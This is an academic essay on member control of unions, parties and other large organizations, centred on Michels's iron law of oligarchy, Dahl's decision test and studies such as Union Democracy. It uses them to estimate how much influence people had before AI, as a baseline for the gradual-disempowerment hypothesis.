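# Member control of large organizations before AI: the iron law of oligarchy and the baseline for measuring lost influence

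## What member control is and why its earlier level matters

Most large organizations act in the name of people who do not run them. A trade union acts for its members, a company for its shareholders, a co-operative for its owners and a public agency for citizens, but a much smaller group of officers, executives and officials makes the daily decisions. Social scientists have argued for more than a century about how far the larger group can direct the smaller one. The best-known pessimist among them, the sociologist Robert Michels, argued in 1911 that every large organization, however democratic at the start, ends up ruled by a few. The question has lately returned in debates about artificial intelligence, because anyone who says that AI will take control away from people assumes that they had it.

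In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) hypothesize that humans will gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and states as AI replaces their work and decisions, without a sudden takeover. They assume that these three systems are now "fairly aligned" with human preferences, and expect the alignment to weaken as the systems need people less. Under their hypothesis, humans eventually can no longer meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes.

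How large such a loss would be depends on how much say people had to begin with. Suppose the shareholders of a company got their way in two of every ten disputes with its managers before the managers began to rely on AI, and in one of every ten afterwards. The company's statutes give shareholders the last word, yet they now lose nine disputes in ten. AI can account for at most one of those nine, because they were already losing eight. The worry that ordinary people have lost their say is also much older than AI. *Participatory Practices in Organizations* (Lee, 2015) traces the story of lay people giving way to bureaucratic experts back to Michels and to Max Weber, the German theorist of bureaucracy.

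### Members, leaders and control

A member is a person in whose name an organization acts and who has a formal say in it: a party or union member, a shareholder, an owner of a co-operative, or a citizen in relation to a public agency. Employees count as members only if they also have such a say. Leaders are the people who run the organization from day to day, whether voters elected them, a board appointed them or a manager hired them. Member control is the members' collective power to make the organization do what they want when its leaders want something else. The definition specifies disagreement because several situations look like member control until members and leaders disagree.

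Formal control is the control that an organization's written rules give its members, whether or not they can use it. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole make much the same distinction between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, the effective control over decisions. In their model, real authority depends on who holds the information. A union conference may have the right to reject the annual budget but still approve it each year because only the treasurer understands it. The treasurer need not have seized that authority. Aghion and Tirole show that giving an agent more real authority encourages initiative but reduces the principal's control, so the members may have knowingly accepted that trade and benefited from it.

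Participation does not prove control either. Lee cites Philip Selznick's 1949 study of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a US federal agency that invited local people into its work. Selznick found that this policy led to some sharing of power and some co-optation, in which leaders quiet potential opponents by absorbing them.

Benefiting from an organization is also different from controlling it. A patient can benefit greatly from a hospital over which he has no influence. Political scientists of the pluralist school, who held that many groups share power in the United States, pressed this point against the sociologist C. Wright Mills, who had inferred the rule of a "power elite" partly from the wealth of the people at the top. Domhoff (2007), in *C. Wright Mills, Power Structure Research*, recounts their argument that a skewed distribution of wealth could be an accident or the result of events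 abroad, and that an elite might choose to confer benefits on the poor. Domhoff thinks this is a quibble when the distribution is as skewed as the American one, and he keeps "who benefits?" as one of four indicators of power. The other three are who holds the key positions, who wins the decisions and whom informed observers believe to be powerful. He concedes that each is defective alone. The pluralists' objection seems stronger for members and leaders than it was against Mills, since leaders who want to avoid trouble have an obvious reason to keep members content.

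Kulveit and colleagues define alignment as the degree to which a system satisfies what humans want. This measures benefit, but the loss they fear is a loss of influence. In their scenario of "relative disempowerment", people keep their wealth and purchasing power and the economy grows, but their part in economic decisions shrinks. So the premise that systems are fairly aligned could be true even if members control very little, and evidence of weak member control before AI would not refute it. Nor would evidence that people were well served show that they had much control to lose.

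Leaders may also happen to agree with members. The political theorist Brian Barry would call such members lucky. *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund 2005) explains that, in Barry's scheme, an actor's luck is the chance that he gets what he wants without trying, and his decisiveness is how much that chance rises when he tries. An actor has more power the more opposition he can overcome. If Mexico's interests coincide with those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's do, Mexico is luckier than Costa Rica but no more powerful. Similarly, members whose leaders share their views are luckier than other members but no more powerful, and they may lose that advantage when the leadership changes.

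Lukes and Haglund dislike the scheme. They mainly criticize the political scientist Keith Dowding, who extended it to "systematic" luck, the luck of groups that get what they want because of how society is structured. They argue that if someone's interests match the outcomes year after year, chance alone cannot plausibly explain it, and something must be reproducing the match. The objection is fair, and it applies to a union as much as to capitalism. If a union's leaders and members have agreed for thirty years, it makes sense to ask what has kept them in agreement.

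### Dahl's test

The political scientist Robert Dahl proposed a way to settle such questions with evidence. He was responding to Mills and to Floyd Hunter, a sociologist who had concluded that a small business elite ran Atlanta. In *A Critique of the Ruling Elite Model* (1958), Dahl complained that someone who believes in hidden rulers never has to accept being wrong. If a town's visible leaders turn out not to rule it, the believer can suppose that a covert group is behind them, and then that another group is behind that one.

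Dahl wanted to look at decisions instead. In passages quoted in Lukes's *Power* (2021), he asks for key political decisions on which the supposed elite disagrees with any other likely group. The ruling-elite hypothesis passes if, in those cases, "the preferences of the elite regularly prevail". He adds that actual disagreement between two or more groups is a necessary condition, though possibly not a sufficient one. When everybody wants the same thing, the outcome doesn't show who would have won a disagreement.

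To apply this procedure to members and leaders, a researcher would list the important decisions, find out what most members and the leaders wanted in each case, discard the cases in which they wanted the same thing, and count who prevailed in the rest. Suppose the leadership wins all forty votes at a union congress, but a survey shows that most members agreed with it on thirty-six of them. Only the other four votes are evidence about control. Even if each side had an equal chance in every dispute, the leaders would win all four one time in sixteen. Their four wins are therefore a reason to look further, but not enough to establish an oligarchy, meaning the rule of a small group that members cannot effectively direct or remove.

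Dahl applied a version of this count to the city of New Haven in *Who Governs?* (1961). For each decision, he recorded who had initiated the winning proposal, who had vetoed someone else's and whose proposals had failed. He found that different people had the most influence in each of the three areas he studied: urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations. Domhoff later reexamined New Haven using Dahl's interviews, new interviews and documents that Dahl could not have seen. He concluded that landowners and their allies dominated the city in pursuit of growth. Domhoff argues that counting wins is harder than it sounds because politicians claim credit and hide what they did, and researchers often have to wait for archives to open.

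Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz raised a more basic difficulty in 1962, which is that people can also use power to keep disputes from reaching a decision at all. A union committee that sets the congress agenda can leave off an awkward motion, so there is no vote to count. Bachrach and Baratz called such acts nondecisions. Lukes notes that they later insisted that nondecisions are themselves decisions that a researcher can observe. To account for them when measuring member control, researchers can count the motions that members tried to bring and could not, which is fairly straightforward but laborious.

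Dahl's test is a good measure of member control, but it has known gaps. A bare tally of votes will overstate control where leaders block motions and understate it where leaders who expect to lose drop a proposal before the vote. In the second case, members have prevailed, but the minutes don't show it. According to Baldwin's *The Faces of Power Revisited*, in 1976 Dahl redefined influence as one actor's preferences leading to a change in another's behaviour, partly because this made it easier to cover people who anticipate each other's reactions. Baldwin also points out that the count of initiatives and vetoes was only one of six measures of influence in *Who Governs?*, though Dahl's critics have treated it as his whole idea of power.

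### Dilution and capture

Many people who say that they have no control over their union or their government are describing simple arithmetic. Gelman, Katz and Tuerlinckx (2002), in *The Mathematics and Statistics of Voting Power*, define voting power as the probability that a single vote is decisive, and note that researchers have usually calculated it as if voters tossed coins. Take N members with one vote each, where N is odd and a simple majority wins. One member's vote decides the result only if the other N − 1 members split exactly in half. If each of them votes by an independent toss of a fair coin, the probability of an even split is the number of ways to choose half of them, divided by 2 to the power N − 1. For large N this comes to about

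√(2/(πN)).

The probability is about 8% with 101 members and about 0.08% with a million.

Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested the coin-toss model on US and European elections and rejected it. The probability of a decisive vote fell roughly in proportion to 1/N, faster than the 1/√N the model predicts. The model may fail because a million coin tosses almost always land within a fifth of a percentage point of an even split, and elections are rarely that close. When an organization grows from 101 members to a million, each member's chance of deciding a vote falls about a hundredfold under the coin-toss model and nearly ten-thousandfold under a 1/N rule.

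Under either rule, though, the members together have lost nothing, because whatever a majority wants still passes. This is dilution, in which each member has a tiny share of the influence because so many other members hold the rest. In capture, the leaders get their way against the majority, so the members do not control the organization even together, and the result is oligarchy. A man in a million-strong union with honest ballots and a man in a union whose executive ignores the ballots could both truthfully say that their vote changed nothing, but only the second has lost influence to his leaders.

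Capture is what matters for the argument about AI. Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with the disempowerment of humanity at large, and the weakness of a single voter in a large electorate is not evidence of how much humanity as a whole controls. Sceptics who cite that weakness as proof that there was never much to lose misunderstand the claim.

Still, dilution can make capture easier. A member with a one-in-a-thousand chance of mattering has little reason to read the accounts, and a small group that votes together gains much more influence when the other members don't coordinate. In the coin-toss model, such a bloc of 1,000 in an electorate of a million gets the result it wants about 84 per cent of the time, although it casts only one vote in a thousand. The other 999,000 members could easily outvote it if they agreed on something and knew that they agreed.

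### Two unions whose leaders never lose

If a union's leaders win every vote because the members agree with them, Dahl's test gives no result, since there are no disputes to count. The unbroken record is not enough to show either oligarchy or member control. The agreement may be luck in Barry's sense, or the leaders may be adjusting their policy to the members' mood because they fear losing the next election. Walker (1966), in *A Critique of the Elitist Theory of Democracy*, describes the second case as indirect influence that theorists of democracy had credited to ordinary voters, but finds it ambiguous because leaders also shape the opinions they respond to. If the members like the policy because the leaders taught them to, the leaders are influencing the members.

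Lukes regards this shaping of wants as a further dimension of power, which researchers miss if they look only at open conflict. The pluralist Nelson Polsby answered arguments of this kind by saying that an analyst who may assign people their "real" interests can dismiss any evidence that they disagree with him, and his answer still has force. It is hard to establish whether members' views are authentically their own, but researchers can make some progress without settling that question. They can much more easily find out whether a critic can put a case to the members, whether the members have ever turned against a leader, and what happened to that leader. A union in which critics are free to speak and the last unpopular leader lost office has member control, even if it has had no open conflict for a decade.

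Suppose a union's leaders win every vote because no rival can reach the members. The leaders edit the union's journal, hold the only list of members' addresses and employ the branch officials. The rules provide for a secret ballot every few years, so the members have complete formal control. Six in ten members want a different policy on wages, but most of them don't know that the others want it too, and they recognize only one name on the ballot. The union is an oligarchy despite its honest ballots, because the leaders' preferences conflict with the majority's and the leaders prevail.

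Dowding argues, roughly, that some weak groups are worse at collective action because of what they are like, with no opponent to blame. On that view, nobody is stopping these members, who have simply failed to organize. Lukes and Haglund answer that powerful people often create or prolong the difficulty, for instance by making it harder to take part or by controlling access to the media, and that they may do so without any deliberate plan. The dispute matters a good deal for assigning responsibility or finding a remedy. It matters less for the question of control, because members who cannot organize cannot direct their leaders, whatever the cause. In this union, part of the cause could easily be tested by giving a challenger the address list before the next ballot and seeing whether the leaders still win.

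## Michels's argument, step by step

Robert Michels (1876–1936), a German sociologist, joined the German Social Democratic Party (SPD) as a young lecturer at Marburg. He attended its congresses of 1903, 1904 and 1905, and left the party in 1907. According to Linz's encyclopedia entry *Michels, Robert*, his socialism made a post at a German university impossible, so he taught in Turin. He sympathized with the syndicalists, who wanted militant unions rather than parliamentary parties to lead the workers. He had watched the SPD make revolutionary speeches while following a cautious policy, and the failure of a miners' strike in the Ruhr in 1905 made the contrast clear to him. In 1911 he published his explanation in the book known in English as *Political Parties*.

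The SPD looks like a hard case for a theory of oligarchy. Control by a few men would have surprised nobody in a conservative party, but the SPD elected its officials. Drochon (2020) explains in *Robert Michels, the iron law of oligarchy and dynamic democracy* that it also promised to govern the state as democratically as it claimed to govern itself. If even this party had become an oligarchy, other parties were unlikely to avoid becoming one.

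In other respects the SPD was an easy case for Michels. Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* calls it the world's first million-strong socialist party, and it was also the richest and best organized, so the pressures that Michels blamed for oligarchy were unusually strong there. Linz adds that workers' organizations are especially prone to oligarchy, because a leader who has risen into the middle class finds it hard to go back to the factory, and because the members had little education and little access to information. Michels himself thought Germans exceptionally inclined to obey. The SPD is therefore good evidence that democratic ideals don't prevent oligarchy, but much weaker evidence about a small association of well-educated people.

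Michels later became an apologist for Mussolini and ended his career as a professor at Perugia. His later politics cannot make his 1911 claims about organizations false, but they do affect how to read him. Drochon reports that Michels cut or shortened the most hopeful passages of the conclusion for the German edition of 1925, so the thesis differs somewhat between editions. Michels also came to treat the fascist and Bolshevik parties as further confirmation of his law. Linz objects that it matters whether a majority can vote its leaders out or has to wait for their death or a revolution. If "oligarchy" describes the corrupt parliamentary Italy of 1900 to 1914 and Mussolini's dictatorship equally well, the word is too coarse to measure how much control anybody had.

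### The seven steps

Michels (1966), in *Oligarchy*, a reprint of the book's central passages, starts from a dilemma. Workers are defenceless one by one, so they have to organize, but organizing gives them leaders whom they cannot control. He tells this mostly as a story about how parties grow. Taken apart, it has seven steps:

1. The members of a large organization cannot deliberate together.
2. They must therefore delegate tasks.
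3. As the organization grows, the delegated tasks become specialized and need trained, full-time officials.
4. The officials gain knowledge that members lack, control the press and the funds, and stay in office for a long time.
5. Most members are passive, and grateful to whoever does the work.
6. The leaders acquire an interest in keeping their posts, and they absorb or exclude challengers.
7. The members' control over their leaders therefore becomes "purely fictitious".

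Michels thought the principal cause of oligarchy was the leaders' technical indispensability, though gratitude, passivity and self-interest also contributed. His argument therefore depends mostly on its first four steps, and even an organization with active members and selfless leaders would be at risk of oligarchy.

### Size, delegation and expertise

Michels writes that an assembly of a thousand members already runs into trouble with room and distance, and that no orator can make himself heard by ten thousand. Microphones and video calls have since solved both problems, but time is still short. If ten thousand members speak for one minute each, the debate lasts almost seven days and nights. Michels's premise therefore still holds, but it rules out common deliberation, not control, because all ten thousand can still vote. The sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset complained, in a passage that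 Drochon quotes, that Michels proved democracy impossible "by definition", since he counted any separation between leaders and followers as the negation of democracy.

Delegation doesn't have to end members' control either, and Michels describes organizations that tightly restricted their delegates. The early leagues of Italian farm workers required a four-fifths majority to elect a chief, who needed written authority signed by every member before he could negotiate over wages. Any member could inspect the accounts at any time, partly so that each would learn enough bookkeeping to take over the leadership. Some early English unions chose delegates by rotation or by lot. Michels believed that such methods work only on a very small scale, because the delegate's duties soon require oratory and detailed knowledge that someone chosen by lot may not have.

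Michels is surely right about the signatures, which become harder to collect with each new member. He is less convincing about the accounts. A bigger union has more members who can read a balance sheet, and only a few of them need to read it and tell the rest.

His evidence for specialization is better. By 1911 candidates for union secretary had to show that they knew some law and could write a letter. Since 1906 the SPD had also run a school in Berlin for future officials. Of the 141 pupils for whom Michels gives figures, 101 (72 per cent) either already worked for the movement (52) or got a job in it as soon as the course ended (49). The other 40 went back to manual labour. Michels assigns all 141 to 1910–11, but the first three courses had only 31, 33 and 26 pupils, so the figure may be a total for several years.

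He concluded that schools like this one were artificially creating an elite of the working class and widening the gulf between leaders and members. The school gave preference to people who already held office, so the 52 mainly reflect its admissions policy. Of the other 89 pupils, 49 (55 per cent) moved into paid posts. These numbers support a narrower claim, that the movement was clearly acquiring a profession of officials but was also letting new people into it. Neither figure shows whether ordinary members could overrule those officials.

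Max Weber, Michels's mentor, raised a more general doubt about expertise in a December 1910 letter thanking him for an advance copy. In Weber's example, recounted by Drochon, a shoemaker dominates Weber in one sense, because he knows how to make boots and Weber doesn't, but Weber dominates the shoemaker in another, because he pays. Party members, too, pay their dues and cast their votes. But the comparison depends on the customer being able to find another shoemaker, and Michels argued that members could not replace their leaders at short notice, because everyone else was busy earning a living and did not know how the machinery worked.

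### What officials have and members lack

Michels observed that experienced parliamentarians knew when to bring a motion, how to word a question ambiguously and how to obscure a simple issue with technicalities. They could get a favourable vote out of a hostile meeting, or at least silence it. The SPD restricted its members' writing for the capitalist press, and its leaders distrusted socialist journals founded with private money, so dissenters tended to end up publishing in papers that the leaders of the majority controlled. Drochon notes that full-time officials could also travel to make their case at the organization's expense.

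Time in office strengthened all these advantages. A delegate elected for one purpose came to treat the office as his own property, and threatened reprisals if members refused to reinstate him. Michels says delegates stay in office unless extraordinary circumstances remove them or the organization keeps its rules "with exceptional strictness", an exception his later readers tend to overlook. This implies that rules can work, but much later in the book he argues that laws against the dominance of leaders gradually weaken while the leaders do not. He offers this as a lesson of history and doesn't count how often it has happened.

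Michels illustrates the passivity of members with a kind of pyramid. The party's voters form the base. Perhaps a tenth of them, or as few as a thirtieth, belong to a local branch, and far fewer attend its meetings regularly. The officials are above them, and the half-dozen or so members of the executive are at the top. Michels says the majority grumbles occasionally but is delighted that somebody else will take the trouble. He attributes this to the incompetence of the masses, their need for heroes and, in Germany, the legacy of the Prussian drill sergeant.

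Dilution alone would produce the same pyramid, even if the members had no defect. Empty meetings also do not prove that members lack control, since members may stay at home when they are content and come when they are angry. Michels would need to show that angry members also stayed at home, or that they came and lost.

Michels's own experience may have misled him about how passive and grateful members were. According to Drochon's summary of research by the historian Andrew Bonnell, small artisans and independent craftsmen dominated the Marburg branch, where Michels had been active. A good number of its members were printing workers, who relied on university men to write the books they printed and so deferred to them. Weber had already told Michels that the industrial workers of the big cities were more defiant. Linz says that, apart from his own experience, Michels relied chiefly on secondary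 sources, newspapers and magazines, and often did not analyse them systematically. Of the seven steps, the one about passive and grateful members seems to have the weakest support, at least as a description of workers in general.

### Leaders against members and challengers

In Drochon's summary, a worker who became a party official rose to something like the petty bourgeoisie, his children grew up in it, and his loyalty passed from his old workmates to the party that paid him. The party's survival then came before its purpose. In a chapter on the war that he wrote for the English edition of *Political parties* (1915), Michels applied this argument to the socialist parties that had failed to oppose the fighting in 1914. He thought they could not resist a determined state because they had become ends in themselves.

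The leaders also looked after one another. Michels reports that in a number of German towns they took turns as delegates to the party congress. At each meeting one prominent man would propose the colleague whose turn it was, and the members seldom objected or even noticed. Newcomers served a long probation, and a member of eight or ten years' standing might still count as "young". When a Young Socialist movement appeared, the party and union leaders first distrusted it and then took charge of it. Its central committee had four members from the party executive, four from the unions and four from the Young Socialists, so the party and the unions together could outvote the Young Socialists two to one on their own affairs.

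This evidence shows that the leaders had separate interests and the means to defend them, but not that they used those means to defeat the members' wishes. Michels assumed that the workers wanted a revolution and that their leaders were betraying them. Drochon reports that the political scientist Philip Cook argued in 1971 that the rank and file wanted the party's turn towards better living conditions. If Cook is right, the most famous example in support of Michels's argument, a revolutionary party that made no revolution, is not evidence of oligarchy, because leaders and members agreed and Dahl's test excludes cases of agreement. The party's failure to oppose the war isn't evidence of oligarchy either, unless most members wanted the party to oppose it.

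Michels did report some open conflicts. In May 1906, after a dispute with the party's rank and file over a general strike, 24 of the 27 socialist deputies in the Italian parliament resigned their seats, and all but three won them back. Michels saw this as a standard trick, in which leaders offer to resign to show that they are indispensable. But it was the deputies' constituents who re-elected them. The party's members lost to a much larger group, which had its own claim on its representatives. Linz points out that writers on oligarchy have to decide whether a party's leaders should answer to its members or to its voters, and that control by one group can come at the expense of the other.

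Michels attributes the Ruhr miners' strike of 1905, an apparent victory of members over their union's leaders, to a misunderstanding. The leaders didn't want a strike, but they had been threatening one for months, so the miners naturally believed that they had approval. Similarly, he says that when old leaders give in to the members, their submission is "feigned" or they are trying to head off younger rivals.

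This is the kind of theory Dahl complained about, because even a victory for the members cannot count as evidence against it. Michels may be right about the leaders' motives, but a leader who gives in to the members because he fears a rival has still done what they wanted. The political scientist Carl Friedrich called this the rule of anticipated reactions, and Linz thinks Michels was only dimly aware of it.

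So the word "fictitious" is too strong even for Michels's own evidence. He concedes that the members' right to dismiss their leaders restrains the leaders' authoritarian inclinations to some degree, and that a leader has to keep in touch with opinion among the members to whom he owes his position. This weak control may be all that SPD members had, but it means that Michels's evidence doesn't support the claim that members had no control for AI to take away.

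### Remedies that Michels rejected

*Political Parties* has a chapter on each of four ways to restrict the power of leaders: the referendum, renunciation, syndicalism and anarchism. Michels thought all four failed.

A referendum bypasses the delegates and puts a question directly to the members. Socialist parties had seldom tried it, and Michels judged the results poor. Drochon quotes him attributing this to the members' incompetence and lack of time. Michels's remarks on parliamentary skill suggest a further problem, because somebody has to word the question and the leaders are best at that. This is a good objection to referendums that leaders call and draft, but it has less force where a set number of members can demand a vote on their own text.

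Renunciation means that leaders give up the comforts of office and live like the people they lead. The early German party had such leaders. The *Vertrauensmann*, or trusted man, kept his ordinary job, received little or no pay for party work and shared the life of his workmates. According to Michels, professionals replaced him because a complicated organization needs people who work for it full time. Renunciation can remove a leader's financial interest in his post, but on Michels's account the main problem is that leaders are hard to replace. A secretary who alone understands the strike fund is just as hard to replace if he is poor and selfless.

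Michels had been close to the syndicalists, but he argued that they blamed parliamentary democracy for faults that belong to delegation in general. A revolutionary union also has delegates, and its risk of becoming an oligarchy grows as it takes over more of the workers' struggle from the party.

The anarchists came closest to escaping oligarchy, since they rejected fixed organization and had no regular leaders. In Michels's view, this left them with almost no political influence, and whenever they did form organizations, they broke their own principles and faced the same danger as everybody else. His dismissal of anarchism depends on the claim that the weak can achieve nothing without organization. It also assumes that the only choices are fixed leadership and no organization, which rules out a group that coordinates its work while keeping its leaders temporary, as some unions and online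 projects have tried to do.

### What counts as oligarchy

Linz found ten things that Michels calls oligarchy or an oligarchic tendency. They include the mere emergence of leaders, a growing paid staff, centralization, the displacement of a party's goals, the co-optation of opponents and the shift from appealing to members to appealing to voters. Linz says a label that covers so much becomes "quite meaningless", and several of these things can occur without the others. A union may have professional leaders, a large staff and a central office and still do what its members want. Most of the ten are at best warning signs of oligarchy. The two closest to oligarchy itself are that leaders put their own interests before the members' and that members have less opportunity to take part in decisions even when they are willing.

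The sociologist Darcy Leach, in *The Iron Law of What Again?* (2005), likewise defines oligarchy before asking whether anyone can avoid it. She separates legitimate from illegitimate power in the hands of a minority. Suppose a union's members vote to let a committee of five call strikes for the next two years, and can take that power back. The five then decide for everybody, but with the members' authority. If they keep the power after the two years by postponing the election, their rule becomes illegitimate, even though the number of people in charge has not changed. Much of what alarmed Michels about delegation resembles the committee's legitimate power during its two-year term.

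Legitimacy is hard to use as a measure of lost influence because members can approve of leaders they don't control. Michels's members were grateful to their leaders and regarded them as heroes, so someone who equates legitimacy with acceptance would have to call those leaders legitimate, even though the leaders ran the newspapers in which members read about them. Members may also sincerely approve of a founder whom they could never remove if they changed their minds. His power would be legitimate in one sense, but they would have no control over him. The ability to direct and remove leaders seems a more useful test, though Leach's distinction helps avoid counting every grant of authority as a loss of influence.

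### Old elites and new ones

Michels's account begins with a group of equals who gradually lose control to their officials. Weber replied that democratic parties are often founded by intellectuals and so start out as aristocracies. Michels himself gives an example from the early years of the General Association of German Workers. In 1864, a member named Vahlteich proposed a change to its rules. Its president, Ferdinand Lassalle, threatened to resign, and the association expelled Vahlteich. Where a party starts under a dominant founder, rules and officials may bring more people into its decisions. The political scientist John May argued in 1965 that Michels is better understood as a theorist of how parties become democratic, a reading that Drochon calls somewhat counterintuitive. At the least, early equality needs to be established for each organization, because Michels measures what members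 lost against what he believes they had at first.

Drochon reads the book as an account of an endless struggle. He relies on two images from its last pages. In the first, a dying peasant tells his sons that treasure is buried in his field. They dig everywhere and find none, but the digging improves the soil. In the second, democratic movements are waves that break one after another on the same shoal. New accusers denounce the old leaders as traitors, defeat or join them, become a ruling class and then face accusers of their own. On this reading, democracy is the repeated challenge to elites, which benefits people even though it never ends the rule of the few.

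One part of Drochon's interpretation is doubtful. Near the end, Michels names two "regulative principles", and Drochon reads both as remedies that democracy itself produces, namely education and competition between parties. The first principle, a tendency towards criticism and control, fits that reading. The second is an "effective counter-tendency" towards ever more complex parties that rest increasingly on "the competence of the few". That sounds much more like a force working against criticism and control than a second remedy. Drochon has firmer support in the chapter on struggles among leaders, where Michels says that a party that cannot do without autocratic leaders can at least change them.

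Members gain more control from such changes when challengers need their votes. A rival who can win only with those votes has to offer members something, and the leaders in office may have to match it. Members have no say if he can win through a deal with other officials instead. A union that replaces one unresponsive clique with another every ten years has a lot of movement in Drochon's sense but gives its members very little control.

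Dahl argued in 1989 that a political system in which parties compete need not be an oligarchy, even if every party is one. Citizens may therefore have some say over their government through parties whose own members have hardly any say in running them. A finding of oligarchy inside the SPD would not show how much control Germans had over the state.

### A tendency, a usual outcome or a law

Michels states his conclusion at three strengths. He says that organization "implies the tendency to oligarchy", that members rarely manage to get rid of a leader, and that the formation of oligarchies "affects every organization", socialist or even anarchist. The book's most famous sentence, "Who says organization, says oligarchy", belongs with the last claim. But Drochon notes that the original German has *Tendenz zur Oligarchie*, a tendency to oligarchy. The English translators worked from the Italian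 edition, so Anglophone readers have been arguing about a stronger slogan than the one Michels first published.

A little arithmetic helps to keep the three apart. Suppose that in any year a member-controlled organization has a chance *s* of slipping into oligarchy, and that the members of an oligarchy have a chance *r* of recovering control. If both chances stay the same, the share of organizations that are oligarchies eventually settles at

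*s* / (*s* + *r*).

A tendency requires only that *s* is above zero. With *s* and *r* both at 5 per cent, there is a tendency towards oligarchy, but members still control half of all organizations at any time. If *r* falls to 1 per cent, oligarchy becomes the usual outcome, covering about 83 per cent of organizations. If members never recover control (*r* is zero), every organization eventually becomes an oligarchy. With *s* still at 5 per cent, about 92 per cent do so within fifty years.

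Michels devoted most of his effort to *s*. His seven steps explain how members lose control, and much of that explanation holds up against criticism as an account of a tendency. Even Jacobin, which calls the law seriously flawed, grants that large parties at least tend to become dominated by their professional functionaries. The iron law depends just as much on *r*, but there Michels mostly asserts that revolts fail and that the leaders always win if they stay united, though his own chapter on their quarrels shows that they often don't.

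The organizational theorist Thomas Diefenbach, in *Why Michels' "Iron Law of Oligarchy" Is Not an Iron Law* (2019), denies that any of the steps is necessary. Members need not let delegates stay for decades, and officials need not control the only newspaper. Since each step can fail, oligarchy is not inevitable, which is enough to refute the law. Oligarchy could still be the usual outcome, because most organizations could take every step without having to. Similarly, one large organization controlled by its members would disprove the claim that all large organizations are oligarchies, but not the claim that they usually are. A defender of the law could reply that the exception hasn't become an oligarchy yet, but would then need to specify how long that should take.

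The three versions of Michels's claim imply different baselines for measuring any later loss of control. If oligarchy were an iron law, members of every old and large organization would have had almost no control before AI, and so very little to lose to it. If oligarchy is only the usual outcome, most members had little control to lose, but a minority had a good deal. If it is only a tendency, members could have had almost any level of control, so researchers would have to measure it in each organization. To choose between the last two versions, researchers need to know how often members lost control and how often they regained it, which Michels never counted.

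## Tests in unions, parties, co-operatives and online projects

Most researchers testing Michels's law looked for an organization that had escaped it. Estimating how often members keep control requires selecting many organizations without knowing how they turned out, and measuring them all in the same way. This is much more work, so the literature on oligarchy contains several celebrated exceptions but hardly any counts of how often such exceptions occur.

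### The printers' union

The best-known exception is the International Typographical Union (ITU), which organized printers in North America. Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman studied it in the decade after the Second World War, interviewed more than 400 of its members and published *Union Democracy* in 1956. Tolbert and Hiatt's *On Organizations and Oligarchies* summarizes the evidence in that book that the union was democratic. Two organized factions opposed each other, the key offices changed hands fairly often, and ordinary members followed and took part in the union's politics.

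The turnover is the most useful part of this evidence, because where rivals keep winning the top jobs in direct elections, leaders clearly need the members' votes. A lack of turnover is harder to interpret, since members who never vote anybody out may be content or helpless.

Lipset and his co-authors traced all this to events in the union's early history, which had made open opposition respectable. Several features of the union kept opposition respectable, and each blocks a step in Michels's argument. Members could use referenda to bring issues to a vote, so the leaders did not fully control the agenda. Officials earned little more than printers did, so they had less to lose by leaving office. The members elected them directly, and were harder to win over than a small body of delegates would have been. Printers also worked odd hours and spent much of their free time together, so they discussed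 union politics with one another.

Tolbert and Hiatt think it is impossible to determine how much each of the four features contributed. The ITU had all four, so any one of them, or any combination, might have been enough. To separate their effects, researchers would need to study unions that held referenda but paid their officials lavishly, or unions with small pay gaps and no referenda. The answer would matter to anyone hoping to reproduce the ITU, because another union can copy its rules on referenda much more easily than its members' social lives.

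The two factions are even harder to classify, because they were a sign of the union's democracy and probably also one of its causes. Each had a reason to expose the other's misconduct. But an organization that has lost its opposition can't restore it just by recognizing its value.

Lipset and his co-authors rebutted the iron law in their book, which AcaWiki's summary, *Union democracy*, describes as an extended rebuttal of Michels. But they largely agreed with him that every organization has oligarchic tendencies, and they presented the ITU as a rarity. If they were right about that, their book is weak evidence that oligarchy is the usual outcome in unions.

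### Unions that changed course

Michels also predicted that organizations would grow more cautious as their officials came to care mainly about keeping them alive. Scholars had long treated American unions as textbook examples of this conservatism. In *Breaking the iron law of oligarchy*, Voss and Sherman (2000) studied why some of these unions had recently taken up radical goals and tactics. They compared local unions that had changed substantially with others that had changed little, and traced the difference to a political crisis that brought in new local leaders, to staff who had been activists in other movements, and to pressure from the national union.

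These locals show that an organization can become bureaucratic and later turn radical, which is very hard to explain on Michels's account. It is much less clear whether their members gained any control. Two of the three causes, the outside activists and the national union, came from beyond the local membership. In a summary of the research, published by the Scholars Strategy Network (2013), Voss describes the change partly as a break with the "inward-looking" work of servicing existing members. Members who liked that service may well have opposed the change. A leader who spends their dues on recruiting non-members might be overruling them even if the recruiting saves the labour movement.

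The same difficulty affects older studies of how organizations change their goals. Tolbert and Hiatt recount David Sills's 1957 study of the March of Dimes, which had mobilized thousands of American volunteers since the 1930s to pay for polio research. By the time scientists found a vaccine in the 1950s, the organization had a full-time staff, long-term contracts and much experience managing volunteers. Instead of disbanding, it took up birth defects, a broader goal that it was less likely ever to finish. Although the organization seems to have become an end in itself, its leaders defeated the volunteers only if the volunteers wanted to stop, and they may have been happy to carry on.

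The United Auto Workers (UAW), the American car workers' union, is a more direct test of whether members can recover control. According to *No Union Democracy No Union Revitalization*, a ZNetwork article that argues for democratic reform of unions, a group called the Administration Caucus completely controlled the UAW for more than seventy years. In 2020 the union settled a criminal complaint with the US Department of Justice. In a referendum that followed, 64 per cent of those voting chose to have members elect the top officers directly, and members soon voted the caucus out.

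This comes close to a natural experiment. The members and the industry were much the same before and after the rules changed, yet a caucus that had held power for seven decades lost once members could vote on it directly. The result suggests that the method of election had been protecting the leaders, and it supports the ITU study on that point. The comparison is less clear because the criminal case changed the rules and may also have discredited the caucus. The members also needed federal prosecutors to get a direct vote, so although the union escaped the iron law, Michels could fairly have said that its own democratic procedures had failed.

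### Did party members once have more control?

Many political scientists believe that party members have lost influence since the middle of the twentieth century. In one common version of this view, the old mass parties, which depended on large memberships, became "cartel parties" that depend more on the state and less on their members. If this is right, members had real control in the 1950s and much less by the end of the century, and the 1950s would be a convenient baseline for measuring later losses.

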